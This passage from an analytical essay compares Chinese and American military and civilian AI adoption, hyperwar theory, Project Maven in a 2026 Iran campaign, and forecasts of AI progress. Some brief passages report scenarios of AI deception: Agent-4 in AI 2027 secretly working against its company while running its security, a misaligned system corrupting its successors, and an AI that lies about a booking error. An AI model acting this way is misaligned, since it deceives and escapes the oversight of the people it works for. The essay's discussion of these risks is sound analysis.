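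The priced Chinese contracts total $535.5 million over two years. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were worth up to $800 million. The Chinese figure excludes all classified contracts, and the American one is a ceiling that the Pentagon may never reach, so we can't conclude from them that the PLA spends less on AI.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and found demand for decision-support systems, better sensors and software that combines data from many sources. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many of the requests set short development times so that the PLA can test ideas cheaply instead of waiting for a breakthrough. This approach could help an army learn quickly, or it could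 produce many prototypes that nobody uses, and requests for proposals cannot show which is happening.

### Purges in the middle of the buying

The Communist Party was removing senior people from the military procurement system during the same period. Li Shangfu, who had run the PLA's equipment department, became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post seven months later. The Party expelled him for corruption in June 2024.

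In theory, purges could help or hinder fusion. Kania and Laskai suspected that bribery and familiarity had led top commanders to keep buying from state conglomerates even when a private company may have had something better. Removing corrupt officials might therefore help newcomers in the long run. In the short run, a procurement officer whose former boss is in prison has a strong reason to delay an unusual contract or give it to a supplier nobody will question.

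The purges did not stop the PLA's small AI purchases. The PLA announced 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. The total value grew by 12.5%. Buying might have grown faster without the purges. Their effect on large purchases is unknown, because the largest weapons programmes, where corruption would be most profitable, are probably missing from the public data.

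### The obstacles Chinese specialists describe

Chinese military journals contain franker accounts of these problems than official speeches do. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the others came from the defence industry and universities.

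Data is one of their main worries. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still writes some data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units cannot use it to train their systems. Different branches also have trouble sharing the data they have. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and the authors doubt that exercises and simulations can make up for the lack of combat data.

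Fusion could help with some of this. Several authors want commercial data-processing firms to make military training data better and cheaper. But no Chinese company has combat data to sell. American forces have been able to collect it in Iran, though their testing may have other problems.

The authors also warn that commanders may reject recommendations that a system cannot explain, and that unreliable AI could hit friendly forces or escalate a crisis. Other articles criticise sensors, vulnerable networks and weak drone video links. Bresnick adds that the authors find fault with the PLA's standards and testing. Kane and Chaudhry raise similar concerns about trust and testing at the Pentagon. Most of the Chinese experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

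Nearly all of the evidence predates ChatGPT, and many of the writers had no access to secret programmes. Researchers who want funding have a reason to stress what is missing, but censorship discourages open criticism. Some obstacles may have shrunk since then, especially in language processing, but better models do not digitise paper records or provide experience of war.

*China Bets Big on Military AI*, a separate article by Bresnick, suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making could limit its use of AI decision support. A tool that helps a junior commander decide faster is of little value if he has to wait for permission from above. Bresnick also doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled staff and notes that China still depends on foreign chips for its most demanding AI work.

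### What would count as 70% penetration

China set official targets for civilian AI adoption in August 2025, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. An opinion article in the *South China Morning Post* notes that it does not go as far as pursuing AGI.

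The State Council does not define the percentage or say whether it refers to people, firms or devices. Summaries of the target differ. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the state broadcaster, mentions only "smart terminals", meaning devices. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) includes AI agents. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, interprets the target as covering AI applications in general, with devices and agents as examples.

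The penetration rate depends heavily on what is counted. In a town with 100 workers, of whom 80 own a phone with AI features, 30 have tried an AI agent and five use one every day at work, the rate could be 80%, 30% or 5%. The State Council's list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. People replace their phones every few years, so on the loosest reading China could meet its target simply because manufacturers had stopped selling models without AI, even if no factory or hospital changed how it works.

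This also makes the target useless for a comparison with the United States. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. If Beijing announces 70% the following year, it may be counting phones rather than firms. A fair comparison would require asking a similar sample of Chinese firms the Census Bureau's question, and also how much of their work had changed.

Some of the follow-up plans are easier to check. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. The plan for the energy industry, also translated by CSET, calls for at least five specialised models. But officials can meet the first target by publishing a list, and the number of models is weak evidence of how many factories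 use them well.

AI Plus also relies more on persuasion than the theory of an all-powerful state would suggest. The State Council mostly tells ministries and provinces to "encourage", "support" and "explore". It promises public money, government purchasing, training and shared computing power. It also asks officials to be more tolerant of failed trials, which could matter because a hospital director who expects to be punished for a failure will wait for someone else to go first.

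### Ding's diffusion deficit and the replies to it

Jeffrey Ding thinks great powers rise largely by spreading general-purpose technologies. He finds that China spreads new technologies less well than it invents them, and calls this gap a "diffusion deficit". If he is right, we can infer little from impressive Chinese models about how soon an ordinary Chinese firm will benefit from them, and analysts who count patents or compare laboratories will overrate China's power.

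AI Plus, the national campaign for AI adoption, could support Ding's view or weaken it. Kania and Laskai read Xi's attention to fusion as a sign that fusion was going badly, and by the same reasoning AI Plus suggests that Beijing sees a problem with adoption. But the campaign may also work, and Ding's measurements predate it, so they cannot include its effects.

Those who think he underrates China point to its robots, cheap open models and manufacturing. Robots are good evidence that Chinese factory owners will invest in automation, but weaker evidence about AI, because an industrial robot that repeats the same weld all day may contain no AI. Still, an owner who has already reorganised a production line around robots may find the next change easier, and American factories gained this kind of experience with electricity.

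Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, remove much of the cost of buying AI. DeepSeek's ideas spread quickly among Chinese developers, but Ding's question is about the firms that use AI. American companies can download the same models, so open models speed up adoption in both countries. They give China an advantage only if its firms make better use of them, or if American models are unavailable or too expensive there.

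The argument from manufacturing is the strongest of the three replies, especially for military power. The State Council lists China's complete industrial system among the country's advantages in AI, and according to The Decoder, fusion lets the PLA draw on Chinese strengths in smart manufacturing and robotics. Ukraine's drone makers still need Chinese parts. Once drone guidance software works, a country that can build drones cheaply and in large numbers will probably put it into service faster than one that can't. This advantage comes from the factories, and the party-state's power to give orders may add little to it.

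### What open sources can settle

The evidence supports the claim that Beijing can pressure companies in ways that Washington cannot. It also supports part of the claim about military transfer, since private suppliers now win a large share of the PLA's small, public AI contracts. For the civilian economy, the 70% target is not evidence of adoption, and the case for a Chinese lead is much stronger in manufacturing than in office work or medicine.

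Judging whether China adopts AI sooner than the United States requires knowing how long adoption takes in each country, and far less is known about China. Auditors, journalists and former officials have documented the Pentagon's delays in detail, but the PLA allows no such scrutiny. Outsiders can see its tenders, parades and small contracts, but not whether a brigade has stopped using an approved system or a model has waited two years for a security review. Anyone who compares American delays with Chinese plans will therefore conclude that China is faster, even if it is slower.

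## Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Some defence writers expect that once both sides in a war use AI, combat will speed up until people can no longer make most of the decisions. This theory of sudden acceleration is older than ChatGPT and does not depend on AGI.

In *On Hyperwar*, a July 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain use "hyperwar" to mean war in which human decisions are almost absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed this cycle, often called the OODA loop. For example, a pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a response and carries it out, then looks again.

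### Why the slower side would lose

Husain and Allen begin their argument in the book *Hyperwar* with the limits of human commanders, who need time and attention for every decision and eventually have to rest. Software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware, so the supply of decisions becomes almost unlimited.

Concentrating force lets a small side beat a larger one if it is stronger where the fighting happens and the enemy can't send reinforcements in time. Commanders have to choose targets and routes while allowing for many possible enemy responses. Husain and Allen think machines could coordinate large numbers of sensors and weapons, gathering them for an attack and then scattering them again. They also expect that if the enemy shot down some of the drones, the others would adapt.

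Autonomous weapons also need only energy and ammunition, not food or medical evacuation, so a larger share of the force can fight. Remotely piloted drones provide only part of this benefit. Signal delays make high-speed air combat difficult, and an enemy can jam the link to the pilot. Commanders therefore have a reason to use autonomous aircraft even when a human pilot is fast enough.

Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, concludes that an enemy with a much slower loop could not respond. Suppose two forces each take ten minutes to complete the loop, and one automates it and cuts the time to one minute. That force can now act ten times before the other replies, and the reply is to a situation that no longer exists. The slower force might remove its own people from the loop to catch up. Both sides would then take one minute, and neither would have an advantage or be able to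 put people back safely.

Husain described this dilemma in an interview with C4ISRNET (2017). Giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety and transparency, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy that could decide and act faster. He still expected people to decide whether to start a war and commanders to set its aims. He also thought a person might have to approve each shot for the foreseeable future, particularly in smaller conflicts.

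In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfight contest in which AI easily beat a human F-16 pilot. Husain, whose company had worked on autonomous piloting, sees this as a sign of what is coming, though he acknowledges that some people questioned whether the rules were fair. A dogfight also suits his theory unusually well because a fraction of a second can decide it. In other attacks, the decision accounts for less of the delay. If approval takes half an hour and the missile then flies for an hour, automating the approval shortens the attack from 90 minutes to 60.

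### The Chinese version

The term "battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writing. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) traces the idea to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected AI to speed up combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace. Commanders would keep final authority and supervise the machines but would not take part in each combat decision.

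Chen's article appeared in the same month that AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The match led to high-level PLA seminars, and some Chinese military writers compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak because Go players can see the whole board and know every legal move.

Kania quotes several senior officers who expected AI to transform warfare. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!", though he regarded a mixture of human and machine intelligence as the highest form of intelligence. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander in northern China, hoped that large amounts of data would make command more "scientific" and the battlefield easier to understand.

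Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatisation department, described AI as the last stage of a process in which the PLA first had to digitise its information and then connect its networks. This order is a problem for any theory of sudden change, because an army that still keeps some of its data on paper, as the Dalian Naval Academy authors complained, cannot hand all its decisions to machines.

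Kania found no agreed PLA theory of AI in war. She thought the PLA's habit of centralising command might lead senior officers who distrust their subordinates to prefer advice from a machine, but the same desire for control might make them unwilling to let the machine decide. Her report also illustrates how rivalry can spread the idea. PLA writers studied American military AI closely because they feared falling a generation behind, and Kania then warned Washington that China might be more willing to take people out of the loop.

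### Scharre's warning about escalation

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, connects the American and Chinese ideas in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book, starts with the number of units a person can manage. Armies usually group three to five smaller units under one commander because nobody can direct a hundred at once. AI could coordinate thousands of drones directly. People would set the goals and supervise, but over time they might hand over more of the fighting to AI.

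Scharre worries most that people could still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to control its escalation or end it when they want to. For example, an automated system might misidentify a stray drone as an attack and fire, and the other side's system might respond within seconds. Neither government would have time to discover the error. This could happen even if both systems worked as designed.

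He thinks a complete loss of control is unlikely in the near or medium term and would probably take decades to develop. He also expects delay because armies have adapted slowly in the past. By 1916, defenders could fire an average of 200 shots at each soldier advancing across open ground, compared with two in the Napoleonic era, yet armies needed three and a half years of the First World War to adapt their tactics. Armies that fear defeat have a strong reason to change, but they still have to work out what to change and find time to retrain.

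### Faster combat without better AI

Hyperwar resembles an intelligence explosion because both involve a loop that becomes too fast for people to follow. The mechanisms are very different, however.

| | Intelligence explosion | Hyperwar |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | AI helps to build better AI | Each side fears a faster enemy |
| What speeds up | AI research | Decisions in combat |
| Main limits | Harder research problems and scarce chips | Weapon flight times, jammed links and commanders who won't delegate |
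| Who has to adopt AI | One AI company may be enough | At least two opposing armed forces |

In hyperwar, rivalry makes commanders delegate more decisions to AI, which raises the tempo of combat but does not make the AI more capable. Once both sides have removed people from a decision, further gains in speed have to come from better software, communications or weapons. Combat can provide training data, but engineers must collect it, retrain the model and test the result. Hyperwar is therefore a theory of one large jump in tempo, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to help produce the next.

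Hyperwar could happen alongside an intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, commanders take people out of the loop after AI research has produced superintelligence. But hyperwar could also happen with AI that never improved again, if both armies had bought it, connected it to their weapons and learned to trust it. Allen and Husain (2021) recognised this condition in *AI Will Change War*, where they described America's challenge as organisational transformation because they thought the technical transformation had almost arrived.

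### Maven's nine years

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At the time, its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes what the programme has since produced.

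Palantir's Maven Smart System displays drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision software marks possible targets. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move information between eight or nine systems by hand. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Much of the gain therefore came from connecting data, and better AI could not have done this without access to the data.

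In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's evaluations also produced the 2024 accuracy figures that Kane and Chaudhry cite, in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and analysts identified 84%.

Maven's speed was useful despite its lower accuracy because people checked its labels. If the corps had removed those people to save more time, no one would have checked for the 400 errors. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then, but there are no newer public accuracy figures to show whether it could now work without human checks.

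Adding a language model to Maven took less time than building the platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and US forces used the model through Maven in Iran about 15 months later. An established platform can shorten adoption. But Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg did not order Maven to be made into a formal programme with its own place in the Pentagon budget until 9 March 2026, nine days after the attack on Iran began.

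### The campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign, on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed using AI to manage data for the campaign, and that 1,000 targets were hit on the first day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in 38 days. That count does not separate the targets found by AI from the rest.

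It is also hard to tell how much AI sped up the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called its scale nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If the 2003 assault reached about half the scale without Maven, the tenfold figure must measure something else, perhaps how much work a given number of staff can do. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief calling the Iran campaign the first large operation that AI really drove, but he was describing his own company's product. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

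The pace of strikes fell after the first day. The 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged 342 a day, about a third of the first day's total. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. By CSIS's count, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Maven may now be able to suggest targets much faster than US forces can hit them. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Project Maven claim of 5,000 targets in one day and a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. Meeting that goal around the clock would produce 24,000 decisions a day, more than the number of strikes in the first 38 days of the campaign. Aircraft, ammunition or a lack of worthwhile targets would limit the campaign long before the speed of targeting decisions did.

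People remained in that loop, at least formally, so this was not hyperwar by Husain and Allen's definition. With Maven, analysts are supposed to check the AI's labels, and a user orders the strike. According to Klare, officers supposedly review every target before the order. But a review can become too short to be useful. If 20 people had worked around the clock on the first day's 1,000 targets, they could have spent about 29 minutes of staff time on each. At 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that people may come to approve whatever the machine recommends. Commanders could therefore lose much of their control without deciding to give it up.

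The worst known error happened on the first day, when a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps had not recorded that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school on an AI-generated list that had not received enough human supervision. Officials, however, told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. An outdated map could have misled a person or a machine, but a faster system leaves less time for somebody to notice the mistake.

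The White House said all 13,000 targets were legitimate. News organisations reported that civilian buildings were destroyed, but there is no public error rate for comparing Maven with earlier methods. The campaign is also poor evidence about a war between two equally automated forces, because Iran was a much weaker opponent.

### Whether faster targeting wins wars

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that AI will lead to quick, decisive robotic wars. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that when AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. For example, an AI system might predict that a building contains weapons. That prediction is only as good as the images and maps behind it, as the Minab strike showed. A commander must also judge whether destroying the building would serve the purpose of the war and justify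 the danger to people nearby.

Armed forces may lack both data and judgement in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that organisations will become more complex as they try to supply both, and that enemies will attack them (abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022). Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect "organizational friction, and chronic controversy", whereas Husain and Allen expect near-instant decisions.

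The Iran campaign fits their argument better than it fits hyperwar, since the Carnegie Endowment found that faster strikes did not bring strategic success. Brookings points out that leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as Vladimir Putin did in Ukraine in 2022. A partial advantage in AI would not remove that risk. A critic in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, adds that the race for speed may destroy the reflection and adaptability that made Boyd's loop useful.

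The reply in The Cipher Brief accepts that people should make most military decisions. It concerns a narrow class of decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and in which an enemy may be willing to take humans out of the process. Ships already rely on highly automated defences against ballistic missiles, and a crew that stopped to discuss each interception might not survive. This is a good argument for automating some defences, but a much weaker one for automating decisions about a list of buildings that staff can check over several days.

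Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before language models became common in military work. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, says such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. That work is closer to judgement than labelling a vehicle is. A better model might therefore improve some of the decisions that Goldfarb and Lindsay thought AI would leave to people. It could give a president better forecasts of how Iran would respond to each option, but the president would still have to choose what to demand and when to stop fighting.

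## Which delays each kind of scenario leaves out

Husain and Allen explain why commanders might hand decisions to AI, but not who would pay for the software, approve it or teach soldiers to use it. Other accounts of AI's pace also have gaps, often different ones.

### Eight cases compared

In the table, "models" means that a delay affects how fast the main events happen, or that a policy or argument deals with it directly. "Mentions" means the delay appears, but the main events would take about as long without it. "Omits" means it has no role. The table excludes Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures because they are records of what happened, not scenarios. The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably move up or down a step.

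| Delay | AI 2027 | Chan and colleagues | RAND's eight futures | RAND's crisis exercises | Horowitz and Kahn | The Pentagon's 2026 drive | China's fusion and AI Plus | Hyperwar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Models | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Omits | Mentions | Omits |
| Diminishing returns | Models | Models | Omits | Omits | Mentions | Omits | Omits | Omits |
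| Testing and safety pauses | Models | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Models | Mentions | Mentions |
| Security approval | Mentions | Omits | Omits | Omits | Mentions | Models | Mentions | Omits |
| Budgets and contracts | Mentions | Omits | Omits | Mentions | Models | Models | Models | Omits |
| Staff and training | Mentions | Omits | Omits | Omits | Models | Models | Models | Mentions |
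| Law and politics | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Models | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
| Physical production | Models | Mentions | Omits | Omits | Mentions | Omits | Mentions | Mentions |

RAND's eight futures have no dates, so they don't specify how long any delay lasts. AI 2027 is rated only "mentions" for budgets and contracts because slow Pentagon purchasing does not delay OpenBrain's research in that scenario.

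The two explosion cases mainly cover delays in research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. But their equation extends only as far as software quality, so it includes none of these delays.

AI 2027 is the only case that models delays both inside the laboratory and outside it, in factories, but it deliberately omits gradual adoption. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that the scenario explores what happens when full superintelligence arrives in an ordinary human world, rather than how AIs that are 30% smarter would automate an economy already reorganised by AIs that are 25% smarter. This simplifies the story but leaves out the years in which ministries and firms might have learned from weaker systems.

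The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, made a similar choice openly. CFG listed 25 factors for its scenarios and kept nine as core parameters, each of which either happens or doesn't. That gives 512 combinations, which it reduced to a manageable set. It dropped "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, because it thought uptake depended heavily on capability, competition and whether the systems were safe enough to sell. Uptake therefore never varies independently of those factors in the scenarios. Yet two countries can have the same models and use them very differently, as Jeffrey Ding argues.

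CFG also discarded any scenario with an arms race but no automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a top security priority without it. That seems too strict, because governments can start a race out of fear of a breakthrough, as China does in one of RAND's futures.

The adoption cases have the opposite gap, since they leave out a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to improve step by step. Beijing's penetration targets for 2027 and 2030 make no provision for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The Pentagon's 30-day rule at least assumes that new models will keep arriving, but Hegseth's strategy does not cover what would happen if they arrived ten times as fast. In CFG's *The future of AI*, the Plateau scenario assumes that firms need years to integrate AI because of customisation, security reviews and staff training. But AI progress also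 stalls in Plateau, so the scenario combines slow adoption with slow research.

Leaving out a delay does not always make a forecast worse. AI 2027 predicted the leading company's revenue for late 2025 quite well, although it says little about how customers adopt AI. Its estimate of how much AI would speed up research was much less accurate. Second Thoughts argues that, by the forecasters' own later estimate, this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level. At first, then, the delays that AI 2027 modelled carefully led to larger errors than the ones it left out. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026 suggests that research has since caught up considerably. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption, because a firm can pay for AI long before it changes how it works.

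### Why the missing delays matter

Suppose researchers need five years to build a capability and an organisation then needs three years to put it to use, for a total of eight years. If AI cuts the research to 1.5 years, research is 3.3 times faster, but the total falls only to 4.5 years, which is 1.8 times faster. Even if research took no time, the organisation would still need three years.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

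| Situation | Research | Adoption | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 years | 3 years | 8 years | – |
| AI speeds up research only | 1.5 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 1.8 times |
| AI also does much of the adoption work | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 years | 2.7 times |
| The government also waives the wait for a budget | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 2 years | 4 times |

For the third row, suppose that two of the three years of adoption go to work such as connecting databases, writing paperwork and training staff, and the remaining year is spent waiting for the next budget. If AI does the work four times faster, it takes six months, but the wait for the budget still lasts a year, so adoption takes 1.5 years.

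In the last row, the government releases the money at once. A better model cannot make that decision, though fear of a rival might push the government to make it. Alexander's example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and government support, and already knew how to build and staff factories. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could manage a comparable change in about a year, and Alexander admits he is sceptical.

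Some uses need hardly any adoption. Researchers at an AI company and hackers at an intelligence agency can start using a new model almost immediately. If adoption takes one month, faster research shortens the whole process from 61 months to 19. That makes it 3.2 times faster, almost the full gain from research.

A single number for "the pace of AI" can be misleading, because the same research speed-up could transform cyber operations long before it changes how an army plans its logistics. AI 2027 concentrates on a use where adoption is relatively fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor chose many of their examples from hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.

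Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to the laboratory, where their hundredfold gain in coding speed makes research only about five times faster, but they don't extend the calculation to the ministry.

The example also assumes that adoption starts only when research ends. In practice, an agency can get security clearances for its engineers and tidy its data before a model exists. If it could do half of the three years' work in advance, the remaining delay would be 1.5 years, even without help from AI.

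### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 and their best-known critics attended a two-day workshop at CSET, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had talked to both sides, then drafted a joint article, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

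Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a 2025 Asterisk article on "strong AGI" with colleagues including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 team. They agree that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 team only narrowly agreed, since at the time Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

They also think that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks but still fail at simple tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but an AI might book one to London by mistake and then lie about it.

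Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, as Kapoor and colleagues wrote, but this already looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which included 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematics, unlike many sciences, needs no laboratory. Even so, AI seems to have progressed faster in mathematics than either camp expected.

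On safety, they agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that society therefore needs other protections. They oppose giving present AI systems autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think spreading AI through the economy is generally good, but they don't think everyone should adopt it as fast as possible. They all think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt one will happen.

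Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks, since saying that something is possible, or would not be very surprising, commits a person to little. The policy agreement is more substantial because Narayanan and Kapoor support some precautions against an event they consider unlikely.

The main dispute is still whether a laboratory can build strong AGI without the feedback from real use that Narayanan and Kapoor consider necessary. In the example above, suppose that two of the five years of research are spent getting such feedback and cannot be shortened. The other three years shrink to 0.9, so research takes 2.9 years. The whole process then takes 5.9 years instead of eight, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

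The camps also disagree about how long AI's current weaknesses will last. The AI 2027 team thinks developers will fix the errors that make AI unreliable, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer, and believe people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. High benchmark scores do not settle this dispute, because the camps disagree about how far success on a benchmark carries over to a job.

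Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on how organisations use AI can limit the damage if alignment fails. The AI 2027 team agrees for weaker systems but expects such restrictions to fail against superhuman ones.

### A fast frontier and a slow society

Both accounts could be right for a while, with research accelerating inside a few companies while most hospitals, ministries and firms continue to change slowly. AI 2027 describes such a period in the spring of 2027, when OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any person but most academics, politicians and journalists underestimate the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project says they underestimate it partly because few people have access to the newest models and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction.

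Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use their chips to speed up research. The public might therefore not get better products, and slow adoption would be partly the companies' choice.

Neither camp expects a very large gap between AI capability and real-world use to last. The AI 2027 team thinks superintelligence would soon help governments and factories catch up, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability can get that far ahead. If a few laboratories had strong AGI for a decade and the economy barely changed, both camps would have been wrong about something important.

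But even a short gap could shift power. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. A company with secret access to a frontier model could use it to influence officials who don't know what it can do. Neither would need the wider economy to adopt AI first.

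Open models would normally limit such an advantage. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed models by four months. If research were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the present pace. The lag might also grow if governments press companies to stop releasing open models, as Alexander expects them to do once AI becomes good at hacking.

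Alexander concludes that if events move this fast, there may be no time for a public campaign or a new law, and safety could depend on a chief executive, a board and a handful of alignment researchers. Outsiders might have more influence if companies had to publish their arguments for why a system is safe.

Slow adoption also offers some protection. A dangerous fault in a new model does less harm if no power station or army depends on it, and delay gives people time to find the fault. This protection is weakest inside the laboratory, where adoption is fastest. In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, although the model is secretly working against the company. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice such problems, and that a misaligned system could corrupt its successors.

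They also give reasons why the gap might be less dangerous. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give governments more time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might obtain similar models quickly enough to prevent anyone from dominating.

The gap would be worst where an attack spreads by itself but the defence needs many people to act. AI might help to design both a virus and a vaccine within days. The virus would then spread from person to person, while factories would have to make the vaccine and health workers inject it into each person.

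## Observations that would tell the two accounts apart

Under either account, a laboratory could progress quickly for a while as the society around it changes slowly, so seeing this would not tell the two apart. That requires a signpost, which is an observable event or measurement that is more likely under one account than the other. The more the likelihoods differ, the more the observation should change someone's mind.

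### How much an observation should count

Suppose an official gives the two accounts even odds. To update on an observation, the official divides its probability under the first account by its probability under the second, then multiplies the odds by the result. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if AI research sets the pace | Probability if adoption sets the pace | Effect on the odds if it happens | Effect on the odds if it doesn't |
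|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a sustained twofold speed-up in AI progress | 0.7 | 0.1 | × 7 | × 0.33 |
| AI writes a rising share of code | 0.95 | 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 0.25 |

Seeing the speed-up would raise the official's probability for the first account from 50% to 88%. Seeing AI write more of the code would raise it only to 54%, because a company that simply liked its coding tools would show the same trend. The absence of that trend would change the probability more, lowering it from 50% to 20%, because a laboratory could hardly be automating its research if AI never wrote more of its code.

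Measurement errors weaken even a good signpost. Suppose a method shows a twofold speed-up 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. The probability of that result is then 0.62 under the first account and 0.26 under the second, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.4, whereas an error-free measurement would multiply them by seven.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to this measurement, estimating that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, less than a doubling. One year is also a short test of whether the speed-up will last.

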